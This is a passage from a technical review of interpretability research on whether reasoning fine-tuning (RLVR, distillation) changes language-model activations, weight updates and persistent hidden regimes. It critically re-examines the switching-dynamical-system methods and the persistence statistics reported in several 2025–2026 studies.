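CKA fell after distillation but stayed high after RLVR. The overlap of 0.484 after RLVR means each position keeps roughly six or seven of its ten nearest neighbours, compared with about one after distillation. RLVR therefore kept the global layout but rearranged a fair part of the local layout.

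At the function level, they tested whether the "linear readout" was preserved by training a linear classifier to recognise the topic of news articles from the first model's activations, then applying it unchanged to the second model's. The classifier transferred better across the RLVR pair than across the distillation pair. But news topics have little to do with reasoning, so a classifier that detects whether the model is about to check a result would be a more relevant test.

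The scores for individual numbers fit the paper's conclusion less well. Chan and colleagues describe the rotation for the ProRL pair as nearly a one-to-one matching, but its score of 0.161 is much closer to what a random rotation would give. Their description fits the two SimpleRL pairs, which scored 0.95 and 0.99 on the same traces. Other RLVR pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.81. On general questions, every RLVR pair except ProRL scored above 0.96. RLVR thus seems to alter activations more on long mathematical reasoning than on general questions, as expected if it changed something specific to reasoning. Some of the low scores may be noise, because the best rotation is poorly determined in directions where activations hardly vary.

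Chan and colleagues call the local rearrangement irreversible because it remained after they turned both models into embedding models. That training made the models' individual coordinates line up again (0.863 for the ProRL pair), but the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours barely changed, from 0.484 to 0.474. The result shows that this particular training, which wasn't designed to restore the old neighbourhoods, did not restore them. They suggest that RLVR brings related reasoning steps closer together, which would be interesting evidence for modes, but they did not test this.

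### How far the average activation drifts

Huan and colleagues measured how far the activations of the Qwen3-14B models described earlier had moved from the base model's. They gave every model the same queries and found the two directions along which each layer's activations varied most, called the first two principal components. They then averaged the activations' positions along these directions within each layer, then across layers, and calculated the distance between each model's average and the base model's.

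| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Imitation of long-form reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Imitation of answers without long-form reasoning | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

On mathematics, imitation moved the average about twice as far as reinforcement learning did. On tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning and imitation of long-form reasoning moved it almost equally far, but average accuracy rose from the base model's 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% with imitation. The size of the drift is therefore a poor guide to what the model can still do.

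Drift also doesn't track how much a model's reasoning has improved. The model trained to imitate answers without long-form reasoning drifted furthest, yet its AIME 2024 score rose only from 13% to 16%. Much of the drift may reflect the teacher's style.

The average of a model's activations can also stay the same when their distribution changes. If one model's activations stay near zero and another's alternate between +10 and −10, both average about zero, but only the second model switches between two states.

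### Which connections inside the network matter

A model could keep the layout of its activations and still route information differently between its layers. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) studies these routes with edge attribution patching. The method treats each attention block and each MLP as a node in a graph, with edges running through the residual stream to every later block.

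The importance of an edge is how much the model's prediction error would change without it. Removing the edges one at a time would take far too long, so the method estimates all of them from a single forward and backward pass:

> change in error ≈ −(gradient at the later block) · (output of the earlier block)

The gradient measures how the error responds to a small change in the later block's input. If the error rises by 0.02 for each unit added in some direction, and the earlier block adds 3 units in that direction, removing the earlier block's output should lower the error by about 0.06. This estimate is linear, so it can be wrong when removing an output changes the computation a lot.

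Zhang, Hao and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. In three pairs, reinforcement learning on freshly sampled answers mostly made the edges stronger on average and their strengths more varied. On the longest stretches of text from the MATH problems, average strength rose by 7% in a DeepSeek-Math model, and the entropy of the strengths rose from 0.27 to 0.29. In a Mistral model, average strength rose by 13% and entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.32. By one measure, a few extreme edges dominated less in both models. The fourth pair used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, and its edges did not become consistently stronger.

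This doesn't establish new internal organisation, because each model was scored on its own answers rather than on the same text. The researchers kept only questions that both models answered correctly at similar length, which helps, but a difference in style could still change the scores. The models had also had supervised training before reinforcement learning, so none of them started as a raw base model. An edge's score combines the size of a signal with the sensitivity of the error to it, so a higher score does not always mean more activity. The study does support the claim that reinforcement learning tends to spread influence over more of the network's connections, which could happen with or without lasting modes.

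### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all the matrices in the network.

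"Unchanged" here means a difference of at most 0.00001, and some results depend heavily on that tolerance. For one Mistral model, the unchanged share falls from 81% to 52% under a much stricter tolerance. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to the number format and found 68.3% of the weights unchanged in Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model, compared with 18.8% in the matching model trained to imitate long-form reasoning. Even in the reinforcement-learning model, the other 31.7% is more than four billion weights.

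Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a training run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original, and every weight in the two models agreed to within 0.0001. Any two such runs would end close together, though, because at the run's learning rate of 0.0000005, fewer than 400 steps could move a weight by only about 0.0002 in total.

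How many weights change seems to depend more on whether training uses the model's own text than on whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate its own correct answers, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. This is close to the control missing from the token-level comparisons, although it measures weights rather than predictions.

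### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. Reinforcement learning often changes a weight by around 0.000001 per step. If the software adds each step directly to the 16-bit weight, even 1,000 steps in the same direction leave it unchanged. If the software keeps a 32-bit copy, those steps add up to 0.001, which is enough to change the 16-bit weight. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that updates with a 32-bit copy can change every weight.

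*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) concludes that the learning rate is the main factor. In its tests, reinforcement learning became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, and the rates that work are so low that rounding erases most updates. Supervised training usually takes larger steps. The paper also cites an experiment in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers removed the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues cite the same result and add that performance did not improve, so the tiny extra changes may have had little effect. The evidence on performance is thin, though. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) notes that a reinforcement-learning study reporting identical results in both formats gave no numbers.

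Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, and found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding can't be the whole cause, because the training software keeps its gradient sums and optimiser state in 32 bits. Unless it also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, updates can still be rounded when they are applied to the weights, as described above.

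### Where the changes fall

According to Zhu and colleagues, each step of RLVR stays close to the current model, and the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the step lands. They describe this structure by splitting each weight matrix into simple parts. Each part maps one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with a strength called its singular value. The directions of the strongest parts are called the principal directions. After RLVR, the singular values were almost identical to the starting model's, and the principal directions had rotated only slightly. Supervised training changed both much more, even in Huan and colleagues' matched pair.

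A small rotation follows partly from a small update:

> sin(angle of rotation) ≤ size of update / gap between singular values

If the gap is 5 and the update has size 0.1, the principal directions can rotate by at most about 1.1 degrees, whatever the update's direction. To show that RLVR avoids these directions, one would have to compare its updates with random ones of the same size.

Zhu and colleagues also report that visible changes fall less often than chance on the weights most important to the principal directions, and more often than chance on small weights. Five training runs from one starting model changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60 in one layer, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. When the researchers rotated the weights of two layers without changing the model's output, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

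Rounding could produce all three patterns to some extent. An update small enough to be rounded away on a large weight can still change a small one, the same weights are small in every run, and a rotation changes which ones are small. The training experiments are stronger evidence. Updating only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress of the options tested. Updating about 70% of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy.

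### Why small movements leave the dispute open

A small change to the weights can have a large effect over hundreds of steps. Suppose a model alternates between calculating and checking, and has a 0.8 probability of continuing the same activity in the next sentence. A trace of 200 sentences then contains about 40 switches. If training raises that probability to 0.95, the trace contains only about 10. Training could do this by slightly changing a few predictions at the points where the model might switch. The model would still spend half its time on each activity, and its activations could have the same average and layout as before.

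None of the similarity measures would detect this, because they don't use the order of the activations. Shuffling the token positions in the same way for both models would leave the matching of individual numbers, CKA, neighbour overlap and the average drift unchanged. Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR optimises "trajectories" through an existing landscape, but they measured only the landscape. Their traces also came from a third model, so neither model in a pair generated the text it was measured on.

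The comparisons are evidence against a large reorganisation under RLVR, because a new mode that moved activations far on the tested text would have lowered CKA. But a mode could lie along a direction that contributes little to the overall layout, and the backtracking vector described earlier shows that a single direction can strongly affect what a model writes. The ProRL model also lost about a third of each position's ten nearest neighbours, so how it moves between nearby states may have changed.

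The large changes in distilled models are equally hard to interpret. Distillation replaced almost all the nearest neighbours in the pair of models that Chan and colleagues tested, but a model can rearrange its activations completely and still pass through the same phases in the same order. Testing whether it does requires fitting a separate model of how the activations at each step depend on those at the previous step.

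## How are hidden regimes recovered from activations?

Researchers recover regimes by fitting a switching dynamical system, a statistical model in which a hidden regime determines how a continuous state moves from one step to the next. When applied to a reasoning trace, the model assigns each sentence to a regime and estimates how long each regime tends to last. These estimates depend heavily on how researchers compress the activations and how many regimes they allow. A switching model can fit well even when the activations change smoothly and have no separate regimes.

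### A hidden chain with a linear rule for each regime

A switching dynamical system has two parts. The first is a Markov chain of hidden regimes, in which the next regime depends only on the present one. A transition matrix T holds the probabilities, so the entry in row i and column j is the chance of moving from regime i to regime j. The second part is a linear rule for how the state z moves:

> z(t+1) = A z(t) + b + noise

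Each regime has its own matrix A, its own fixed vector b and its own amount of noise.

For example, let z be a single number and A be 0.5 in both regimes. In regime 1, b is 1, so z halves its distance from 2 at every step. In regime 2, b is −1, so z halves its distance from −2 at every step. Starting from 0 in regime 1, and ignoring noise, z goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If the chain then switches to regime 2, the next values are about −0.13 and −1.06. Someone who sees only these numbers has to work out both the rules and when the switch happened.

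These models date back to control engineering work around 1970. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) motivate them partly with the example of neurons. A neuron's voltage hovers around a baseline, spikes when it crosses a threshold and then returns, so a separate simple rule can describe each phase. Their real data, however, were the movements of professional basketball players.

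They also point out that the timing of a switch can't depend on z in the standard model. They tested this on a simulated point that travels around an oval track, following four regimes. The standard model switched at random moments rather than at the bends, so the paths it generated looked nothing like the oval. Their "recurrent" version makes the chance of each switch depend on z, and it reproduced the laps.

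This limitation matters for language models. The text so far determines every activation, so whatever makes a model start checking its work must be present in the text and the activations. Harrasse and colleagues use the standard version, which can describe how often regimes change but not what triggers a change.

### From a trace to a sequence of regimes

Their method has five steps.

1. The model writes complete solutions, and a program cuts each one into sentences at the punctuation.
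2. The researchers record the activation at the last token of each sentence, at one chosen layer.
3. An encoder called CEBRA compresses each activation into a short vector, z.
4. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation fits the switching model to the sequences of z.
5. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) selects the number of regimes.

The last token of a sentence can gather information from the whole sentence through attention. Averaging over all the tokens separated the regimes less clearly than using the last token, and predicted the next step less well. But the network also uses the last token to predict how the next sentence begins, so its activation reflects the coming words as well as the finished sentence. Harrasse and colleagues prefer middle layers because they expect the coming output to dominate the final ones. Some of their results still come from the final layers,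 where, by their reasoning, a regime might be little more than a forecast of the next few words.

#### Compressing the activations

Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, introduced CEBRA for recordings from animals' brains. It is a neural network that learns from pairs. For each item, training chooses a partner that should end up nearby and several other items that should end up far away. In the work on reasoning traces, the partner is a neighbouring sentence. The other items are distant sentences from the same trace or sentences from other problems. Training minimises

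> loss = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the sentence's vector and its partner's, each s₋ is the similarity between the sentence's vector and that of one of the other items, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ = 0.5, the partner has similarity 0.8 and three other items have similarity 0, the loss is 0.47. It falls to 0.34 if the encoder moves the partner to similarity 1. Training therefore rewards the encoder for placing neighbouring sentences close together.

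CEBRA can find real structure using only the timing of recordings. Schneider and colleagues applied it to recordings from the hippocampus of a rat running along a 1.6-metre track, and it arranged them in a loop that resembled the rat's position.

#### Fitting the rules

Neither the rules nor each sentence's regime is known at the start, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. Expectation-maximisation therefore starts from a guess at the rules and alternates between two steps. It first uses the current rules and the whole trace to calculate the probability that each sentence belongs to each regime. It then re-estimates A, b and the noise for each regime by least squares, weighting each sentence by its probability of belonging to that regime, and updates T from the expected number of moves between regimes. After 50 rounds, it assigns each sentence to its most probable regime.

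When Harrasse and colleagues update T, they add 1 to every expected count, which pulls each row towards equal probabilities. They describe this as a prior that encourages persistence, but it is not what produces long-lasting regimes. If a regime continued 90 times and switched to the only other regime 10 times, the prior would lower its estimated chance of continuing from 0.90 to 91/102, or about 0.89.

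#### Choosing the number of regimes

Adding regimes nearly always allows a closer fit, so the method charges a penalty for each extra parameter:

> BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln N

N is the number of sentences. The fit with the lowest BIC is selected. If z contains 8 numbers, each regime has 64 parameters in A, 8 in b and 36 for the noise. A fifth regime would add these 108 parameters and 8 more in the transition matrix. With 10,000 sentences, it would have to raise the log-likelihood by 534, or 0.053 per sentence, to lower the BIC. With 40,000 sentences, 0.015 per sentence would be enough.

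Real activations almost certainly don't follow a few linear rules exactly, so each extra regime is likely to improve the fit a little. With a larger sample, these small improvements can justify more regimes even if the underlying activity is the same. Reasoning models tend to write more sentences per problem, so a fair comparison would use the same number of sentences from each model.

### Other ways to find states in a trace

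*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fitted a similar switching model using principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores sentence order, instead of a trained encoder. The first 40 components captured about half the variance in final-layer activations from eight models. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and a related criterion pointed to four regimes.

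On traces held out from fitting, the switching model predicted 68% of the variation in the next state (R² = 0.68), compared with 51% for one linear rule. In a closer comparison within the same 40 components, four regimes reached an R² of 0.74 and one regime reached 0.58. The fitted rules transferred much better to a new task than to a different language model.

This study doesn't compare models before and after reasoning training. None of its eight models was a reasoning model, so regimes of this kind are not by themselves evidence of reasoning fine-tuning. The traces were also short, averaging about four transitions each (about 40,000 transitions in 9,800 traces), so they provide little information about a regime that lasts for ten sentences. The study also excluded transitions where the activation barely changed, which may have removed some steps where a model stayed in the same regime.

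*CTRLS* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states to control a language model, and aims to make it explore a wider range of solutions. The method summarises each reasoning step by the main directions of variation among its token vectors, then clusters the summaries. A separate component learns how the clusters follow one another, and reinforcement learning then adjusts this component while the language model stays frozen. Because the method uses the states for control, its success wouldn't show that the original model already switched between modes.

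### Four measures of switching

Harrasse and colleagues describe each fitted chain with four measures. The following transition matrix shows how they work.

| | To regime 1 | To regime 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From regime 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| From regime 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At each step, the chain leaves regime 1 with probability 0.1 and regime 2 with probability 0.2, so an average stay lasts 10 steps in regime 1 and 5 in regime 2. Over a long trace, the chain moves from regime 1 to regime 2 about as often as it moves back. If p is the share of steps in regime 1, then 0.1 × p = 0.2 × (1 − p), so the chain spends 2/3 of its steps in regime 1 and 1/3 in regime 2.

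- **Persistence** is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. Here it is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.8, or 0.87.
- **The effective number of regimes** is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. For 2/3 and 1/3 it is 1.89, slightly below the 2 that equal use would give.
- **The distance from uniform switching** compares each row of the matrix with equal probabilities, taking half the sum of the absolute differences. The rows give 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.35.
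- **The spectral gap** is 1 minus the size of the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.3.

The smaller the spectral gap, the more slowly the influence of the chain's starting regime fades. A chain that starts in regime 1 has a probability of 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.7ⁿ of being there n steps later. This probability is 0.90 after one step and 0.72 after five, and it approaches 0.67 as n grows.

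In some analyses, Harrasse and colleagues instead calculate persistence as the plain average of the matrix's diagonal, which would give 0.85 here. The difference is small in this example but can be large if the model rarely uses one of its regimes.

The distance from uniform switching also overlaps with the other measures. If there are K regimes, each with more than a 1/K chance of continuing and less than a 1/K chance of moving to any particular other regime, the distance equals the average chance of continuing minus 1/K. When every regime has a 0.8 chance of continuing, the distance is 0.3 with two regimes and 0.6 with five. With the effective number of regimes as K, this formula matches the average results that Harrasse and colleagues report for their eight models to within 0.02. The distance can therefore be higher simply because the fit uses more regimes.

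All four measures assume that the next regime depends only on the present one. If so, squaring the matrix should give the probabilities of moving between regimes in two steps. In the example, a chain in regime 1 has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 chance of being there two steps later. Harrasse and colleagues compared such predictions with the fitted sequences. For reasoning models, the predictions were mostly closer than in a control that scrambled the order of the regimes, while the results for base models were more mixed. This supports the chain as a rough summary of the labels, but doesn't test whether the labels correspond to modes in the network.

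### Persistence that comes from the method or the text

A switching model returns as many regimes as the researcher asks for, whatever the data. Harrasse and colleagues tested how much the regimes depend on sentence order by shuffling the sentences within each trace and fitting the model again. On two mathematics benchmarks, the regimes in the shuffled traces still lasted 1.3 to 4.6 sentences on average. Five equally common regimes in random order would last an average of 1.25 sentences.

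Stays can be long just because one regime is more common than another. If one regime covers 90% of the sentences and another covers 10%, in random order, the average stay is 5.6 sentences. With sentences in their true order, stays ranged from 2.2 to 8.0 sentences and were longer than in shuffled order in all 12 comparisons on the two benchmarks. Order therefore contributes to persistence, but the average stay in shuffled order is a better baseline than a stay of one sentence.

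Shuffling also destroys the ordinary phases of a solution, so this control can't distinguish modes in the network from phases in the text. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clustered reasoning steps and fitted a plain Markov chain to the clusters. Some clusters appeared mainly at the start of traces, where the model sets up the problem, and others at the end, where it puts together the result.

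The encoder, CEBRA, may also create some of the persistence, because it is trained to give neighbouring sentences similar representations. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by retraining it with each sentence paired with a random, non-neighbouring sentence from the same trace. For the Qwen2.5-14B base model on grade-school mathematics problems, persistence fell from 0.74 to 0.50. In several other cases it barely changed, and in a few it rose. Training on neighbouring sentences therefore explains a good part of the persistence in some models but little of it in others.

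This control does not remove a related bias. The encoder still pulls together random partners from the same trace, while some of the items it pushes away come from other problems. It can do both by giving each trace its own area. Regimes would then partly reflect which problem a trace came from, and a trace that stayed in its area would look highly persistent.

PCA avoids both biases because it doesn't train on pairs. When Harrasse and colleagues used it in place of CEBRA, persistence was much lower and the traces broke up into more regimes. They treat this as a reason to prefer CEBRA, but the true persistence is unknown, so the lower value could be more accurate.

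There is also a mathematical argument for CEBRA, based on how well each method separates the regimes. It compares upper limits on the two methods' prediction errors, but the method with the smaller upper limit doesn't necessarily have the smaller error. The condition that is supposed to favour CEBRA held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models but only 4 of 16 for base models, so CEBRA may suit reasoning models better.

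Such a difference could affect measured persistence, because each mislabelled sentence can break up a stay in a regime at two points, on entering the sentence and on leaving it. Harrasse and colleagues show that measured persistence can fall below its true value by up to twice the share of mislabelled sentences. With 5% of labels wrong, a true value of 0.87 could be measured as low as 0.77. Two models with equally persistent regimes could then get different scores because one model's regimes are easier to tell apart.

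### When the data no longer fix persistence

If researchers allow too many regimes, no amount of data can determine persistence. Harrasse and colleagues prove this by cloning a regime. In the two-regime example, this means splitting regime 1 into two copies, 1a and 1b, with the same A, b and noise. Whenever the original chain would enter regime 1 or stay in it, the new chain's next state is one of the two copies, chosen at random.

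| | To 1a | To 1b | To 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1a | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| From 1b | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| From 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Because the copies follow the same rule, the new chain gives every sequence of z the same probability as the old one. But persistence has fallen from 0.87 to 0.57, and the effective number of regimes has risen from 1.89 to 3. Persistence would remain near 0.87 if the chain almost always stayed in the same copy, and would be 0.27 if it alternated between the copies. No amount of data can distinguish between these values, because the sequences of z have the same probabilities in every case.

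Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, show when this ambiguity disappears. If no two regimes share the same rule and some technical conditions hold, the data determine the rules and the transition matrix up to a renaming of the regimes. Renaming doesn't change any of the four measures. Cloned regimes share a rule, so the result doesn't cover them. The result also assumes that a switching system generated the data. Harrasse and colleagues don't claim this for language models and treat the switching model as an approximation.

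BIC gives some protection against splitting one regime into copies, because a copy adds parameters without improving the fit. That protection disappears when researchers fix the number of regimes in advance, as Harrasse and colleagues do in some controls, where they use five. Suppose one model has three regimes and another has five, all equally persistent. Fitting five regimes to both could split the first model's regimes into copies and lower only that model's estimated persistence. The second model's regimes would then appear to last longer, even though the two models differ only in their number of regimes.

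### Smooth change or separate modes

A switching model usually predicts the next state better than a single linear rule, but this doesn't show that the network has discrete modes, because a few straight lines can approximate any smooth curve better than one can. If the next state were an S-shaped function of the present one, a switching model could use one regime for the steep middle and others for the flatter ends. These regimes would persist whenever the state moved slowly, even though a single smooth rule produced all the data.

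For example, Linderman and colleagues fitted their recurrent switching model to the Lorenz system, a chaotic system that follows one set of smooth equations, and found that the model approximated it well. Similarly, CEBRA turned the rat recordings into a continuous loop representing the animal's position on its track. A switching model fitted to that loop could divide it into arcs, with one regime for each arc.

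The improvement over one linear rule was also small in the reasoning traces, where Harrasse and colleagues found that switching raised R² by 0.035 to 0.116 on the same two mathematics benchmarks. Their labels draw on the whole trace, including later sentences, so a prediction based on them isn't a true forecast. But on shuffled traces, the switching model did worse than one linear rule, which suggests that access to later sentences alone doesn't produce the improvement.

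A more demanding test would compare the switching model with a single smooth nonlinear rule of similar complexity. Carson and Reisizadeh ran a similar test in a separate experiment, where they inserted misinformation into reasoning dialogues of about 50 steps with Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. A switching model with three regimes reached an R² of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. A gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that can learn smooth nonlinear rules, did worse for both language models. The paper gives its scores as 0.57 to 0.58 in one place and 0.46 to 0.48 in another.

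This favours separate regimes in that experiment. But the models tended either to keep rejecting the false claims or to switch abruptly to accepting them, often just after a misleading prompt. So some of the abrupt changes came from the text, and ordinary mathematical reasoning may have fewer of them.

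## Do reasoning models show more persistent regimes than their base models?

In two of the four model pairs that Harrasse and colleagues compared, regimes last longer in the reasoning model than in its base. In the other two, they last about equally long, but the reasoning model has about twice as many fitted regimes. Persistence is easier to compare when both models have a similar number of regimes, and in every published comparison of that kind, persistence is higher in the reasoning model. The difference could still come from the text, because the researchers analysed each model on its own solutions, and reasoning models write differently from base models.

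### Four pairs of models

Harrasse and colleagues posted their results in July 2026. They compared four pairs of models on problems from GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems. Three pairs each consist of a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model and the model it was fine-tuned from (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or Qwen2.5-14B). The fourth pair is QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers fitted a switching model to each model's traces several times with different random seeds, and used BIC to choose the number of regimes.

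The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with the base model's value first. A smaller spectral gap means the influence of the starting regime fades more slowly.

| Pair | Effective number of regimes | Persistence | Distance from uniform switching | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
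| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

In all four pairs, the distance from uniform switching rises and the spectral gap falls. Persistence rises by 0.12 in the Llama pair and by 0.05 in the 32B pair, but barely changes in the other two. Although the paper's title refers to persistent states, Harrasse and colleagues write that persistence varies between models and treat the distance from uniform switching as their most consistent result.

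The averages cover 16 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Persistence rises in 12 and falls in four, while the distance rises in all 16. The standard deviations for persistence across seeds and benchmarks range from 0.04 to 0.12, and only the Llama pair's average change is clearly larger than the variation within the pair.

For the three distilled pairs, these averages come from the last layer rather than the middle layers that Harrasse and colleagues prefer. Layer choice doesn't seem to matter much for persistence, though. Their figures for middle and last layers together average 0.69 → 0.82 for Llama-8B, 0.81 → 0.81 for Qwen-1.5B and 0.80 → 0.79 for Qwen-14B.

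### Why the distance rises in every pair

The distance from uniform switching adds almost no information here, because the formula given earlier nearly reproduces it from the two columns before it:

> distance ≈ persistence − 1 / (effective number of regimes)

For the Qwen-14B base model, this gives 0.78 − 1/3.00 = 0.45, and the reported distance is 0.43. The next table shows the same calculation for every pair, with the change split into two parts.

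| Pair | Calculated distance | Reported distance | Change due to persistence | Change due to number of regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.39 → 0.61 | +0.01 | +0.20 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.43 → 0.58 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

The most consistent result in the study therefore combines two changes. In the Llama and 32B pairs, regimes last longer in the reasoning model. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, the fit uses more regimes, each lasting about as long as in the base model.

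The larger number of regimes is hard to interpret on its own, since BIC can accept more regimes just because reasoning traces are longer. The number also doesn't always increase. On three of the four benchmarks, Llama-8B has fewer effective regimes after training, and its average rises only because of MATH-500, where the number goes from 3.0 to 5.2.

Subtracting 1/K is still a sensible correction to persistence. If K equally common regimes followed one another at random, the next step would be in the same regime with probability 1/K, which is 0.33 for three regimes and 0.17 for six. A persistence of 0.77 with 5.8 regimes is therefore further above chance than 0.78 with three. The distance is best understood as persistence minus the level expected by chance, not as evidence separate from persistence and the number of regimes.

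### Comparing equal numbers of regimes

Harrasse and colleagues also fitted five regimes to both models in each of the three distilled pairs. The reasoning model had higher persistence on all four benchmarks in every pair, by between 0.05 and 0.30, with an average lead of 0.15. So the difference in persistence doesn't depend on using BIC to select more regimes for the reasoning models.

Fixing the number can create the opposite bias, described earlier, by splitting a base model's few regimes into copies. The Qwen-1.5B base model on MATH-500 may be an example. Its persistence was 0.88 when BIC chose two regimes and 0.59 when the researchers fixed five. The reasoning model, for which BIC had chosen about five anyway, scored 0.75 and 0.76. The sign of the comparison flips because the base model's score changes. (The two analyses may differ in other settings too, such as the layer.)

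One can avoid both problems by looking only at combinations where BIC gave the two models similar numbers of regimes. In eight of the 16, the effective numbers differ by at most one:

| Pair | Benchmark | Effective number of regimes | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 4.80 → 4.40 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
| Llama-8B | SVAMP | 5.40 → 4.40 | 0.63 → 0.84 |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 5.20 → 4.60 | 0.70 → 0.86 |
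| Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 3.00 → 3.00 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 5.62 → 6.00 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 3.50 → 4.25 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | SVAMP | 5.62 → 5.75 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | MMLU-Pro | 6.25 → 6.38 | 0.74 → 0.80 |

Persistence rises in all eight combinations. The increases are largest in the three Llama combinations and range from 0.02 to 0.07 in the others. All four decreases occur in the remaining combinations, where the reasoning model had at least three more effective regimes than its base. This is probably the study's best support for longer-lasting regimes, though it suggests that the effect is modest outside the Llama pair.

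Even with the number of regimes fixed, the distance depends on persistence. With five regimes, the reasoning models' distances are within 0.03 of persistence minus 0.2. Some base models' distances exceed that value by up to 0.14, which happens when a regime switches to one particular other regime more than 20% of the time. This tendency is therefore stronger in the base models. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since a regime that continues 83% of the time has only 17% left for all its successors together.

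### What the controls rule out

Base models make more mistakes, so their regimes might be shorter only because failed solutions have shorter regimes. To test this, Harrasse and colleagues fitted five regimes to GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved.

| Pair | Problems both solved | Persistence | Average stay in a regime, in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,065 | 0.56 → 0.69 | 2.18 → 4.73 |
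| Qwen-14B | 1,116 | 0.71 → 0.90 | 2.86 → 8.65 |

On GSM8K, the difference in correctness clearly doesn't explain the result. On the other benchmarks, the two models solved too few of the same problems for a reliable fit. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. For the same Qwen-14B pair on all the GSM8K problems, persistence fell from 0.81 to 0.75 when BIC chose the number of regimes.

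The shuffled traces described earlier are a second control. If the reasoning model's regimes seemed to last longer only because a few of them covered most of the sentences, its lead should remain after shuffling. Instead, the lead shrank or reversed in all 12 combinations of distilled pair and benchmark. On GSM8K, Qwen-14B's lead in average stay fell from 4.79 sentences to 1.08, and Llama-8B's lead of 1.34 became a deficit of 1.50. In six of the 12 combinations, the reasoning model kept part of its lead, from 13% for Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 to 66% for Llama-8B on MMLU-Pro. Most of the difference therefore depends on sentence order, as the mode account requires, but a difference in how the models organise their written solutions would also depend on it.

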